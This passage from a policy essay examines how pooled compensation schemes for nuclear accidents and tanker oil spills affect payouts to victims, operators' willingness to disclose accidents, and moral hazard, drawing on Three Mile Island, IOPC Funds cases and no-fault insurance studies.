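The insurers advanced money for food and lodging at set daily rates, such as $10 for a child who stayed with relatives and $90 for parents who took one child to a motel. In the first days they often took people's word about where they lived or whether they were pregnant, but later they asked for documents. Bartle told the legislators that the insurers could not both investigate claims in detail and pay them quickly.

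The five-mile limit caused most of the trouble. The first maps were inaccurate, and some municipalities had none. One legislator complained that the insurers had refused to pay people who lived just beyond the line and had left thinking they were inside it.

By 10 August the insurers had paid 3,751 claims for relocation and lost wages, totaling $1,298,324, or about $346 each. Some families returned a total of about $6,000 they had not needed.

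The fishers affected by the *Princess Empress* spill waited about seven months for their first interim payments. Comparing this with Three Mile Island is not entirely fair to the oil system, because a motel bill is much easier to estimate than a lost catch. But any compensation scheme could settle daily rates at the start and pay before anyone has decided who is legally responsible, as the insurers at Three Mile Island did.

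### The claims that took years

The larger claims went more slowly. By August 1979, 113 businesses and 27 government bodies had asked for compensation, and the insurers had neither paid nor rejected any of their claims. Residents and businesses had also filed about 15 lawsuits. A federal magistrate allowed the insurers to make only emergency payments until the court had approved a procedure.

Lawyers combined many of the claims into one class action. In February 1981, a settlement created a $20 million fund for more than 15,000 claims from residents and businesses within 25 miles, and another $5 million went into a public health fund, according to *Legal History of Three Mile Island*, a chronology by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The $20 million fund averaged at most about $1,300 per claim.

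About 2,000 people also sued over illnesses they blamed on the accident. A federal appeals court dismissed their cases in December 2003, more than 24 years after the accident, because the plaintiffs had not shown they received enough radiation to affect their health. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, an industry fact sheet, describes the ruling. No-fault compensation would not have helped these plaintiffs, since it still requires proof of what caused the illness.

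Altogether, the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and litigation costs, according to the NRC. This was about half of the $140 million available from the site's own insurance, so the owners of other reactors paid nothing. In September 1979 the insurers had expected a reserve of about $73 million to be far more than they needed, but they ended up spending nearly that much.

The emergency payments to evacuees made up less than 2 per cent of the total. The NRC's *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000) attributed most of the total to evacuation costs. This can be right only if those costs include much of what the insurers later paid to settle lawsuits.

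### The finding that removes the need to prove fault

Under the oil treaties, victims of a spill of any size can claim compensation without proving carelessness. Price-Anderson guarantees this only if the NRC declares the accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a finding Congress introduced in 1966 to make it easier to recover money after a serious accident.

The declaration removes most of the defences available to the operator and anyone else who might be liable. Victims do not have to prove negligence, and defendants cannot argue that the victims contributed to their own injuries. Victims also have longer to sue. They must still prove that they suffered a loss, how large it was and what caused it, as the NRC's *Determination* (1980) on Three Mile Island explains.

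Even without the declaration, the insurance and the pool pay whatever damages the courts award. But the courts then decide each case under ordinary law, mainly that of the state where the accident happened, and victims may have to prove negligence. The operator would hold most of the evidence, as a shipowner does after a spill.

An accident must release a substantial amount of radiation beyond the site and cause substantial damage there. The NRC's thresholds for the release include a dose of 20 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to a person's whole body. For the damage, $5 million is enough, as is clinical evidence of radiation injury in five people. Nobody can appeal the NRC's decision in court.

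The NRC opened the question in July 1979 and decided it on 16 April 1980, almost 13 months after the accident. A staff panel used assumptions that favoured the victims, imagining a person who moved throughout the accident to wherever the radiation was strongest. Even this person's exposure would have been 4 to 25 times too low to qualify. The highest dose any real person outside the plant received was probably about 0.075 rem, less than 0.5 per cent of the 20-rem threshold.

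Lawyers for the residents argued that a different hypothetical victim, a child who stayed at the edge of the site and was always downwind, could have received enough radiation to the thyroid to meet the test. The NRC replied that no child could realistically have been there for all 43 days of the iodine releases. It admitted that the accident was extraordinary "in ordinary parlance", but concluded that it was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence.

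The NRC made no finding on damage because the accident had already failed the radiation test. A finding would have been difficult, since much of the claimed loss was mental suffering, lower house prices and lost business, which nobody could put a figure on before the lawsuits ended. The NRC also doubted that Congress had meant to count losses not caused by a large release of radiation. The insurers eventually paid about 14 times the $5 million threshold, although some of this went on legal costs.

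### Why the threshold has stayed where it is

The NRC can in principle apply a fixed test soon after an accident, before courts have worked out the losses, and political pressure is less likely to affect the result. But at Three Mile Island, the NRC took more than a year to apply the test. The test also did not measure what most of the victims had lost. They had paid for motels and closed their shops because of an accident that, in the end, exposed them to very little radiation.

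The NRC recognised this problem in 1980, when it described a possible accident that would do even more damage inside a plant and force a wide evacuation, yet release little radiation. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky thought the thresholds reflected an outdated and overly relaxed view of acceptable doses.

The advocacy group Public Citizen and an allied organisation had petitioned for easier criteria in July 1979, on behalf of five residents of nearby Middletown. In 1985 the NRC proposed three alternatives. Two would have cut the whole-body threshold from 20 rem to 5. The third would have replaced the two tests with one, based on radiation or contamination levels likely to cause injury or damage.

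Most commenters on the criteria, largely electricity companies, wanted to keep them unchanged. They argued that Congress had meant to remove defences only after accidents that caused significant injury or loss, and that ordinary law could deal with the rest. An official at one company had already warned, in response to the petition, that a lower threshold would raise insurance premiums and might make cover harder to get. Illinois's nuclear safety department considered the two-part test complicated and slow.

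The NRC rejected the petition in October 2000, 21 years after receiving it. It reasoned that people exposed to 5 rem would not normally have symptoms of radiation sickness, so the lower threshold could cover releases that caused no detectable injury. It also concluded that the single test would conflict with the Act, which requires both a substantial release and substantial damage. Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000) presented the decision as denying help to people the accident had harmed.

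The NRC's reading of the Act is probably correct, so only Congress could remove the radiation test altogether. Until it does, an accident that forces a city to evacuate but releases little radiation will not count as extraordinary. The reactor owners could owe $15 billion for such an accident, but evacuees seeking more than emergency payments might still have to prove negligence.

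## Whether pooling makes an accident cheaper to admit

A company that has an accident often knows about it before anyone else does. If it speaks up at once, others can contain the damage and warn the people nearby. One argument for pooled funds is that they make companies more willing to do this:

1. Companies hide accidents partly because they have to pay compensation once an accident becomes known.
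2. A pooled fund takes over most of that payment.
3. Disclosing an accident therefore costs the company less.
4. Companies therefore disclose more accidents, and disclose them sooner.

Even if all of this is true, it may make little practical difference. That depends largely on how much compensation the company would actually have paid without the pool, and on what else it loses by admitting the accident.

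### How much of the bill the pool takes over

The pool can pay nearly all of a reactor owner's liability above its insurance. In the earlier example of a $3 billion accident, a company with a single reactor would owe $26.3 million. Without the pool, it would owe $2.5 billion, or as much of that as it could raise. But the pool doesn't change what the owner owes when the site's own insurance can cover the accident, as it did at Three Mile Island.

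The claim is weaker for tanker owners. The 1992 Fund pays victims only above the cap on the owner's liability, where the owner would have owed nothing anyway. The cap and insurance, rather than the Fund, therefore keep the owner's costs low, although governments might not have accepted the cap without the Fund.

An owner without insurance benefits much less from the arrangement. The Fund pays the victims, but the owner still owes the first layer of compensation, and the Fund can try to recover that money from the owner. It did so after the *Nesa R3* sank off Oman. In November 2025 the IOPC Funds reported that they had considered dropping the claim because neither the owner nor its insurer had any assets.

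A judgment-proof company also has less to gain from a pool, because it could never have paid the full bill.

### When disclosure is worth it

Suppose an operator has had an accident that nobody else knows about yet. Let *r* be its retained cost, the part of the compensation it pays itself, including its share of the pool. Let *B* be everything else it loses once the accident is known, such as customers, its licence, or fines for the accident itself. If the operator keeps quiet, there is a chance *q* that someone finds out, in which case it loses *r* and *B* anyway and also pays a penalty *F* for hiding the accident.

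Disclosing costs *r + B*. Hiding costs *q(r + B + F)* on average. An operator that simply wants the lower expected cost will disclose if

*r + B < q(r + B + F)*,

which is the same as

*F > (1 − q)(r + B)/q*.

If an accident causes $1,000 million of harm and $300 million in other costs, an operator that pays alone loses $1,300 million by disclosing it. If the operator hides the accident and has a 40 per cent chance of being discovered, it expects to lose $520 million before any penalty. To make disclosure the less costly choice, a penalty for hiding the accident must add more than $780 million to that expected loss. Because the operator would pay the penalty only 40 per cent of the time, it must exceed $1,950 million.

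Suppose a pool leaves the operator to pay $100 million of the compensation. Disclosing then costs it $400 million, and the penalty only has to exceed $600 million for it to disclose. If the largest penalty courts would impose is $1 billion, an operator in the pool would disclose, but one paying alone would not.

The result changes a lot with the other costs and the chance of discovery:

| Other costs (*B*) | Chance of discovery (*q*) | Penalty needed if the operator pays alone | Penalty needed in a pool |
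|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | 40% | $1,950 million | $600 million |
| $3,000 million | 40% | $6,000 million | $4,650 million |
| $300 million | 10% | $11,700 million | $3,600 million |
| $300 million | 80% | $325 million | $100 million |

In the second row, the pool lowers the necessary penalty by $1,350 million, as in the first. But the operator now worries mainly about its reputation or licence, and the remaining penalty of $4,650 million is probably more than any court could collect. A pool does little to encourage disclosure when compensation is a small part of what a company fears.

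Better detection can do more than pooling to get operators to admit accidents. An operator that pays alone but faces an 80 per cent chance of discovery needs a smaller threat ($325 million) than one in a pool with a 40 per cent chance ($600 million).

Even if the pool pays all the compensation, hiding an accident is always cheaper than admitting it when the penalty *F* is zero, because hiding offers some chance of paying nothing. In the first row, an operator with no retained cost would still need to face a penalty of more than $450 million for admitting to be cheaper.

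Instead of fining an operator for hiding an accident, a pool could pay the victims and then recover the full amount from the operator. With the numbers in the first row, an operator that discloses would lose $400 million. One that hides the accident would expect to lose 40 per cent of $1,300 million, or $520 million, so it would disclose even without a fine. This works only if the operator has $1,000 million to recover. The oil treaties remove the liability cap for an owner that caused the damage intentionally or recklessly, but not for one that only failed to report a spill.

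The model assumes that a hidden accident does no more harm than a reported one, but spilled oil keeps spreading if nobody tries to contain it. The extra harm makes hiding more expensive for an operator that has to pay for it, but not for one whose pool pays. The model also ignores the possibility that a low retained cost may make the operator less careful in the first place. Finally, it treats the operator as one person with one set of losses, although the people involved in a ship accident usually stand to lose different things.

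### Costs that no pool covers

The tanker *Agia Zoni II* sank off Greece in September 2017. By April 2025 the 1992 Fund had paid €16.9 million on 192 claims from the spill, according to the IOPC Funds' *Record of Decisions of the April 2025 Sessions* (2025). Greek judges had meanwhile sent five people to trial: the ship's master, two crew members, a representative of the shipowner and a representative of a company that cleaned up the oil.

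The pool may not protect the person who has to decide whether to call for help. The Fund and the insurer pay compensation on the company's behalf, but a ship's master who reports a spill may be supplying evidence for his own prosecution. He might therefore prefer not to report it, even if the company would like him to.

The prosecution also held up some of the compensation. On its lawyers' advice, the Fund stopped paying one of the accused parties until the criminal court had reached a verdict. The Fund said it would then decide whether to pay the remaining claims or try to recover money from anyone the court held liable. Blame therefore affected payments to a claimant that was itself under suspicion, though ordinary claimants never had to deal with it.

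Nuclear accidents raise a different problem for the argument. A large release of radiation sets off monitors well beyond the plant, so the owner can almost never hide it. If *q* is close to 1, the owner discloses with or without a pool. Pooling could matter more for what the owner tells people in the first hours, or for minor accidents that stay inside the plant, although those accidents never draw on the pool.

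### The *Gulfstream* spill

The *Gulfstream* was a 50-year-old unmanned barge that needed a tug to move it. It had spent much of its life on the east coast of the United States. A former chief engineer recalled that it had carried hot asphalt, and that its owners decided to sell it because repeated heating had cracked its cargo tanks. There is no sign that anyone insured it after 2012. Its certificate from the American Bureau of Shipping, which inspects ships for seaworthiness, expired at the end of 2018.

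In September 2022 the barge arrived at a pier in Colón, Panama, where it leaked so badly that it needed pumping to stay afloat. Nobody paid the berth fees, and the pier's operator went to court over a debt of more than $205,000. After three auctions the barge sold for $7,496, which covered the court expenses. It then lay aground on a beach for about seven months. The tug *Solo Creed* collected it on 30 December 2023 and towed it to Venezuela, apparently without major repairs at a shipyard.

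The IOPC Funds reconstructed what happened next mainly from satellite images and ship-tracking data that independent investigators had gathered. On 3 February 2024 the barge was heading north-east from a Venezuelan oil port and trailing a slick at least 40 kilometres long. By 6 February it had capsized off Tobago. Homan, the Fund's claims manager for the spill, writes in his summary, *Gulfstream, Trinidad & Tobago*, that the tug switched off its tracking signal and left without raising the alarm.

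Tobago's emergency agency learned of the spill on 7 February, when something that looked like oil washed up on the south-east coast. The barge had carried about 4,650 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The oil polluted about 15 kilometres of shoreline, including mangroves, and traces reached the Dutch island of Bonaire, about 830 kilometres away, nearly three weeks later. A radio call from the tug would have given the agency perhaps a day's warning, or perhaps four days if it had come on 3 February.

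#### The search for an owner

The ship registry in Zanzibar first listed the tug's owner as an individual in Panama. It later supplied a new certificate, dated a week after the spill, that named a company in Guyana. The authorities could not find that company in Guyana's commercial register. A man in Nigeria told investigators that he had bought both vessels in August 2023. His bill of sale was not notarised, misspelled the barge's name and gave its price as $350,000. The IOPC Funds suspect that his story was meant to draw attention away from the real owners.

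Angolan authorities seized the tug in May 2024 for entering restricted zones around oil fields. Lawyers hired by Trinidad and Tobago obtained a court order to hold it, and guards went on board, but by November the tug had escaped. A satellite search of about 300,000 square kilometres for its radio signals found nothing, and it was still missing in March 2026.

The Fund nonetheless paid compensation. Its director received authority to do so on 1 May 2024, less than three months after the spill. By 6 March 2026 the IOPC Funds had assessed 306 of 357 claims and paid 60.6 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars (about US$8.9 million). About two-thirds of this, 39.9 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars, replaced money that an insured owner would have provided.

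Trinidad and Tobago has recovered only about a fifth of what it spent, but the missing owner is not the main reason. Gonzales reported in the country's *Guardian* newspaper in 2026 that the government's clean-up bill was 311.7 million local dollars. Of the 189.3 million the Fund had reviewed, it had paid about 61 million, queried 84 million and rejected 15 million. The energy minister said his officials could not find the paperwork for some of the previous government's spending. His predecessor replied that civil servants had kept the records. The country had until February 2027 to submit further claims.

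#### Why nobody came forward

The *Gulfstream* case shows that victims can receive compensation without an admission from anyone. Since nobody made one, the case is not evidence that a pool encourages admissions.

This case does not quite refute the argument, because the pool offered this owner very little. Without an insurer, the owner was liable for the first SDR 4.51 million (about $6 million), some 800 times the barge's auction price. Coming forward would also have invited questions about the missing insurance, the false papers and the legality of the cargo, and the owner had good reason to expect not to be found. In the model's terms, *B* was large, *q* was small, and *r* was probably more than the owner could pay, so a penalty for hiding would have gone unpaid too.

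Insured owners behave differently. After the *Princess Empress*, *Marine Honour* and *Terranova* spills, the ships' insurers opened claims offices jointly with the Fund. These cases don't show that insurance and pooling led the owners to cooperate, because none of the owners could easily have disappeared. The *Marine Honour* was hit at a terminal in Singapore, and the other two were local ships that sank in their own country's waters. Owners who buy proper insurance are also likely to be more law-abiding to begin with.

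If a fund pays whether or not anyone finds the culprit, victims and governments also have less reason to look. Trinidad and Tobago's energy ministry told Gonzales that the government was still searching for the tug, but the division in charge had spent nothing directly on the search. The country's pilots' association had paid the roughly €5,000 for the satellite service. This may be due more to a shortage of money than to the Fund, since the government told the Fund it was struggling to find resources for the investigation. The Fund's director has also repeatedly urged the authorities to find the owners and hold them to account. Even so, if pooling lowered *q* from 40 to 30 per cent in the example above, the penalty needed in the pool would rise from $600 million to about $933 million.

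### Oil from unidentified tankers

In the *Gulfstream* case there was at least a wreck as evidence, but when tar washed up in Israel in 2021, the Fund accepted claims based on the tar alone.

If a crew was washing out its ship's tanks, as the Fund's director suspected, the discharge was deliberate, and the main deterrent to admitting it would have been punishment for an illegal act. A pool cannot remove that punishment, and few governments would want it to. An owner who decides to dump oil has also already judged that discovery is unlikely. Pooling was therefore never likely to encourage disclosure of such spills, but it helps victims most in these cases because they have nobody to sue.

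Victims still need some facts about what happened, as a more recent spill off Oman shows. The *Caroline Bezengi*, a 25-year-old tanker carrying about 800,000 barrels of Russian crude, suffered an explosion off Yemen on 8 June 2026. The crew abandoned it three days later, and on 30 June it ran aground inside an Omani marine reserve. *Who pays for a shadow fleet oil spill?* (Gehrke, 2026) reports that the tanker's last registered owner was a Marshall Islands company that had dissolved in February, and that no insurer had been identified. One maritime risk consultant estimated that the clean-up could cost $200 million to $500 million.

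So far the case resembles the *Gulfstream*. But Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Fund had told Reuters it would not be involved in the clean-up costs because the incident was being treated as an "act of war". There was fighting in the region at the time, and some security sources suspected a mine attached to the hull, but as of late August no government had announced a conclusion about the cause. The Fund had not published a reasoned decision either.

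The Fund needs to know whether a weapon sank the ship, though not whether a crew was careless. The crew and the owner are best placed to explain the explosion, but the owner no longer officially exists. Their silence may not hurt Oman in the end. As Gehrke points out, the Fund has the burden of proving that the exclusion applies, and Oman has three years to challenge it in court. In the meantime, Oman was paying for the clean-up itself.

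### What evidence there is

No study appears to have tested whether the oil funds or Price-Anderson led operators to report more accidents or report them sooner. Individual spills cannot answer the question because the record omits those that owners successfully hid.

Researchers could in principle test this for oil, because satellites can detect slicks whether or not anyone reports them, as they did with the *Gulfstream* three days before it capsized. Researchers could compare the share of slicks detected by satellite that crews also reported before and after a country joined the 1992 Fund, or compare insured with uninsured ships. They would have to account for better satellites and stricter policing over the same period. Nuclear power has had too few serious accidents for such a comparison.

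The closest real experiment is in medicine. In 1974 New Zealand replaced most lawsuits over personal injury with payments from a public scheme. An injured patient claims from the scheme and generally cannot sue the doctor for compensation, so the doctor pays almost nothing. If fear of paying damages keeps doctors quiet, they should be noticeably more open in New Zealand than in countries where patients sue.

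Until 2005, some patients could qualify for payment only if the scheme found that a health professional had made an error. This gave doctors a reason to dispute claims that would cost them nothing. A reform that year removed the need to find an error and extended cover to treatment injuries in general.

Marie Bismark and Ron Paterson assessed the scheme in *Health Affairs* in 2006. They concluded that it compensated more patients than malpractice litigation, and did so faster, but had yet to realise its potential for making care safer. Their article is good evidence that no-fault payment helps victims, but it is weak evidence about openness because it analysed how the system worked and did not measure how often doctors told patients about mistakes.

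Even a careful count of doctors' disclosures would be hard to interpret. Patients in New Zealand can complain to an independent commissioner, and doctors can face professional discipline, so *B* remains substantial. Patients also have a legal right to information about their care. If doctors there turn out to be more open, that right could explain it as easily as the end of lawsuits could. Doctors also usually admit mistakes to patients who already know that something went wrong, a situation the crew of the *Solo Creed* could avoid by sailing away.

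## What pooling does to the incentive to prevent accidents

Pooling reduces what a company loses by admitting an accident, which also weakens its incentive to prevent one. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when others bear part of the cost. A cyclist whose insurer replaces stolen bicycles may buy a cheaper lock. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the potential for moral hazard grows with the amount of cover. Pooled funds can cover hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, so the potential is large.

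### A precaution that no longer pays

Adding one choice to the earlier model of disclosure shows the problem. As before, an accident would cause $1,000 million of harm to victims and cost the operator $300 million in other ways. The chance of an accident is 2 per cent a year, but the operator can lower it to 1 per cent by buying a precaution for $5 million a year. The precaution prevents $10 million of expected harm to victims each year, so it is well worth the price.

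If the operator discloses its accidents, the precaution saves it

0.01 × (*r + B*)

a year, where *r* is its retained cost and *B* its other losses. An operator that pays alone saves $13 million and buys the precaution. If a pool leaves it only $100 million of the compensation to pay, it saves $4 million and does not.

Hiding accidents also weakens the incentive to prevent them, because an operator that hides one may avoid paying for it. Suppose the chance of discovery is 40 per cent and the penalty for hiding is $200 million. With a penalty this low, an operator would rather hide an accident than disclose it, whether or not it belonged to a pool.

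| Operator | Expected loss from an accident | Yearly saving from the precaution | Buys it for $5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays alone, discloses | $1,300 million | $13 million | Yes |
| Pays alone, hides | $600 million | $6 million | Yes |
| In a pool, discloses | $400 million | $4 million | No |
| In a pool, hides | $240 million | $2.4 million | No |

An operator that pays alone and hides its accidents finds the precaution barely worth buying. If the chance of discovery fell to 30 per cent, the precaution would save the operator only $4.5 million, and the operator would stop buying it even without a pool.

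A pool can make an operator more likely to disclose accidents but less likely to prevent them. With the earlier $1 billion penalty for hiding an accident, only the operator in the pool discloses its accidents. But the operator that pays alone expects to lose $920 million from an accident, so it buys the precaution. The operator in the pool doesn't, and has twice as many accidents.

Victims then suffer $20 million of expected harm a year with the pool and $10 million without it. Adding the $5 million cost of the precaution brings the total without the pool to $15 million, which is still lower. But if hiding accidents made the harm 60 per cent worse because nobody contained it, the yearly cost without the pool would be $21 million, more than with it. Victims are also more likely to be paid with the pool, since they can hardly claim for an accident that nobody discovers.

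Pooling matters much less when the operator's other losses are large. If they are $3,000 million, the precaution saves $40 million a year for an operator that pays alone and $31 million for one in the pool, so both buy it. A pool also did little to improve disclosure in that case.

Reactor owners are probably in this position. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, while insurers spent $71 million on claims and litigation. Customers, other electricity companies and governments paid for part of the clean-up, but the owner also lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for only three months. An owner with this much to lose on its own site has a strong reason to prevent a meltdown, whoever compensates the neighbours.

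### Money the operator never had

The calculation above assumes that an operator without a pool could pay $1,300 million, but many companies could not. Shavell's judgment-proof argument implies that pooling the part of the bill that exceeds a company's assets does not weaken its incentive to prevent accidents, because the company would not have paid that part anyway.

Suppose that bankruptcy is the worst that can happen to the operator, so it can lose no more than the company is worth:

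| Value of the company | Yearly saving if it pays alone | Yearly saving in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| $400 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| $800 million | $8 million | $4 million |
| $1,300 million or more | $13 million | $4 million |

The two smaller companies skip the $5 million precaution with or without the pool, and pooling changes the decision only for the larger ones. Pooling may therefore reduce prevention very little among small shipping companies, but could reduce it a good deal among wealthy electricity companies.

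Some shipowners have little to lose from a spill. The tankers *Volgoneft 212* and *Volgoneft 239* were both more than 50 years old when they broke apart in a storm in the Kerch Strait in December 2024, releasing several thousand tonnes of heavy fuel oil. According to The Insider's *Rosneft contractors may pay less than 0.01% of damages*, the three companies linked to the ships have few assets and a long history of unpaid debts. Russia's Marine Rescue Service recovered 4.2 million roubles, about $50,000, from two of them in a lawsuit.

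The oil fund can hardly have made these owners careless. By November 2025, Russia had not decided whether to claim from it, according to IOPC Funds (2025). By then, cleaning crews had worked on about 1,500 kilometres of coastline, which cost more than the owners could have paid.

One weakness of the judgment-proof argument is that a government can require insurance. If a poor operator had to insure the full $1,000 million and the insurer charged a fair price for the risk, the precaution would cut its premium by $10 million a year. The operator would buy the precaution even though it could never pay for the accident itself. Compared with such insurance, a pool that charges everyone the same reduces care, even among poor companies.

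Full insurance is not always available, though. In 1957, private insurers would cover only a small part of what a severe nuclear accident might cost. Insurers must also be able to see whether the operator has taken the precaution, and competition may tempt them to charge too little.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, draws on the nuclear system to defend a liability cap on similar grounds. A company cannot pay more than it has, so a cap need not reduce care if it is well above what the company could afford and the company must insure up to it. The tanker caps depend on the ship's tonnage rather than the owner's wealth, so they do not follow this rule, and a large shipping company may be able to pay far more than its cap.

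For most tanker spills, however, the pool has taken over only a small part of the cost. The International Group, the association of shipowners' insurers, told the IOPC Funds that in the 2016 review of the burden-sharing agreements, shipowners had borne 86 per cent of the cost of claims. A share above 60 per cent is supposed to lead to a correction, but nobody made one because claims from the 2007 *Hebei Spirit* spill off South Korea were still open. Moral hazard among insured shipowners therefore depends mainly on how their own insurers price cover and inspect ships.

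### How members can watch one another

The other members pay the $900 million that the pool takes off the operator's bill. If there are 90 of them, each owes $10 million after an accident. The precaution at the first operator's plant is then worth $100,000 a year to each of the others, or $9 million in total. Adding the operator's own $4 million gives $13 million, the same amount the precaution would save the operator if it paid for accidents alone.

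The pool has therefore spread the incentive among 91 companies. The other 90 could restore it through peer monitoring, which means checking one another's safety because each would pay for the others' accidents. But no member would spend $1 million a year on inspections to save itself $100,000. Each would rather leave the work to the others, which economists call free riding. Peer monitoring is much more likely to work if all 90 have to share the cost, which would then be only about $11,000 each.

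US electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after Three Mile Island, to inspect nuclear plants and spread good practice. Trout explains that Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the companies, requires its members to belong to INPO. An owner that refuses inspections therefore risks losing its plant's insurance.

INPO's best-known intervention involved Philadelphia Electric, which operated the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC shut the plant in 1987 after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO had already warned the company's managers about their performance, with little effect. INPO then took the unusual step of sharing its warnings with the company's board and the NRC, and the company's top executives lost their jobs. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes the episode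 in *Hostages of Each Other*, a largely favourable study of INPO.

This is good evidence that competitors can discipline one another, but weaker evidence that pooled compensation makes them do it. Reactor owners had shared liability since the 1975 amendments, yet they founded INPO only after an accident that cost the pool nothing. The retrospective premium was then just $5 million per reactor, too little to justify much inspection. In 1979 the companies feared that another accident anywhere might turn the public and the government against them all.

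Trout likewise attributes the success of nuclear self-regulation partly to fragile public trust and the constant threat of government action. The NRC had already closed Peach Bottom when INPO went to the board, so peer pressure was not the only pressure there either.

Today's larger premiums give owners more reason to watch one another. A company with 20 of the 95 reactors would pay about a fifth of any pooled bill, up to $3.2 billion, so it might find it worthwhile to fund inspections of other companies' plants even if nobody else contributed.

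Oil receivers have far less at stake. A refinery company that receives 10 million tonnes a year pays about 0.7 per cent of the Fund's share of an expensive spill. If refusing to hire an unsafe tanker prevented a spill that would have cost the Fund $100 million, the company would save only $700,000 in levies. Oil companies do inspect tankers before hiring them, but probably much more to protect their reputations and cargoes than to reduce the levy.

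Mutual P&I clubs are the closest equivalent to NEIL in shipping. The clubs in the International Group share large claims, so each has a reason to care which ships the others insure. A club can inspect a ship or refuse to cover it, whereas the 1992 Fund has no such power.

### Road deaths under no-fault insurance

There are more car accidents to study than tanker or reactor accidents. Several US states adopted no-fault car insurance, beginning with Massachusetts in 1971. Under these laws, an injured person claims medical bills and lost wages from her own insurer, and can sue the other driver only if the injury is serious enough. If drivers had been careful partly to avoid lawsuits, these laws were likely to make them less careful and increase traffic deaths.

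Elisabeth Landes, in a 1982 paper in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, compared fatal accidents in states that adopted no-fault laws with those in states that didn't. She estimated that the laws increased fatal accidents by between 2 and 15 per cent, with the largest increases where the law restricted lawsuits most. Paul Zador and Adrian Lund re-examined the question in 1986 with more years of data and found no increase.

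Researchers have continued to disagree. In a 2001 study for the research organisation RAND, David Loughran compared trends across states and found that no-fault laws had no significant effect on fatal accidents or on several measures of careless driving. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, in a 2004 study of all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, estimated that the laws increased road deaths by about 10 per cent. They used statistical methods meant to separate the laws' effect from the reasons states adopted them.

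The question is hard to settle because many states changed their laws in the early 1970s, shortly before fuel shortages and a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour cut deaths everywhere. The shortages and the speed limit may not have affected every state equally. States that chose no-fault insurance may also have differed from the others in ways that affected road safety, such as how many people lived in cities.

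New Zealand's switch to a public compensation scheme in 1974 was more drastic, because it ended nearly all lawsuits over car accidents. Researchers also disagree about its effect on road safety. In 1985 Craig Brown found no sign that driving had become more dangerous. In 1989 Ian McEwin compared Australian states and New Zealand and estimated that road deaths rose by about 16 per cent where governments had abolished lawsuits.

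Evidence about drivers applies imperfectly to companies. Drivers have a strong reason to be careful under any compensation system, because a careless driver may kill himself. Most drivers also had liability insurance before the reforms, so a lawsuit usually cost their insurers far more than it cost them. And the US laws still allowed lawsuits over deaths, the outcome that the researchers counted.

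If no-fault laws did increase deaths by 10 per cent, that is worrying for pooled funds, because the laws removed only a small part of what a driver stood to lose. Even if the laws had no effect on drivers, a company could still take less care under a pooled fund, because it faces no physical danger from its own accidents.

### What the cap on nuclear liability is worth

Economists have tried to estimate how much the liability cap is worth to nuclear reactor owners. The cap is an implicit subsidy because owners do not have to buy insurance for damage above it. The subsidy is worth the damage an accident would cause above the cap, multiplied by the chance of such an accident.

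Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy in 1990. They used the premiums that insurers charged for smaller amounts of cover to estimate the likelihood of very large losses. They put the subsidy at about $60 million per reactor per year before Congress raised the industry's liability in 1988, and about $22 million afterward. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and reduced the $22 million figure to about $2.3 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office put the subsidy at about $600,000.

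The highest estimate for the law after 1988 is more than 35 times the lowest, even before adjusting for inflation. The estimates vary this much because nobody has enough experience of catastrophic accidents to know their probability, and a small change in the assumed chance of a $100 billion accident can easily outweigh everything else in the calculation.

These estimates also put an upper limit on how much prevention the cap could discourage. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk of every accident that exceeds the cap. Without the cap, it would save the owner at most half of the subsidy, or about $1.2 million a year on the Heyes and Liston-Heyes estimate. That is small compared with the cost of running a large reactor, which is well over $200 million a year. On Dubin and Rothwell's estimate of $22 million, the saving would be at most $11 million, enough to pay for a lot of safety work.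 On either estimate, the cap would discourage less prevention if the owner would go bankrupt before paying for all the damage.

None of these figures includes the effect of sharing costs below the cap. When damage from an accident at a one-reactor company exceeds the site's insurance, the other reactor owners pay about 99 per cent of the pooled money. This reduces what the company at fault loses, though it is not a subsidy to the industry, since the industry pays the bill. A complete estimate of moral hazard under Price-Anderson would need to count both the cap and the cost sharing below it.

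### Why large tanker spills became rare

Large oil spills have become much less common since governments created the oil funds. ITOPF, an organisation funded by shipowners that advises on spills, counted about 25 tanker spills a year of more than 700 tonnes in the 1970s, and fewer than two a year in the 2010s. The total amount spilled fell from about 3.2 million tonnes in the 1970s to about 164,000 tonnes in the 2010s. More than two-thirds of the 2010s total came from one ship, the *Sanchi*, which collided with a freighter off China in 2018.

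Strict liability and compulsory insurance came into force internationally in 1975, three years before the first oil fund opened, but their effect is hard to separate from that of other changes. Governments set up traffic lanes in busy waters and agreed international standards for training crews. European countries began coordinated inspections of foreign ships in their ports in 1982. The amount of oil moving by sea also fell sharply in the early 1980s, after the second oil crisis.

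The United States began requiring double hulls on new tankers in 1990, and other countries soon did the same. The second layer of steel can keep the oil inside if a collision or grounding breaks the first. In 2011, Tsz Leung Yip, Wayne Talley and Di Jin estimated from US accident data that a double hull reduced the size of a tanker's spill by 62 per cent on average. Double hulls can't explain the fall in the 1980s, because few tankers had them then.

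Comparing countries inside and outside the oil funds would not isolate pooling's effect on accident prevention, because the same tankers serve both. A tanker may unload in Rotterdam one month and in Texas the next. Owners who improved their ships to satisfy US law also made them safer in other countries' waters.

The decline in spills shows that any moral hazard the oil funds created was too weak to cancel out the effect of better ships, crews and inspections. But spills might have fallen further if owners had paid more of the cost, and the totals don't show whether they would have.

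### Tankers outside the insurance system

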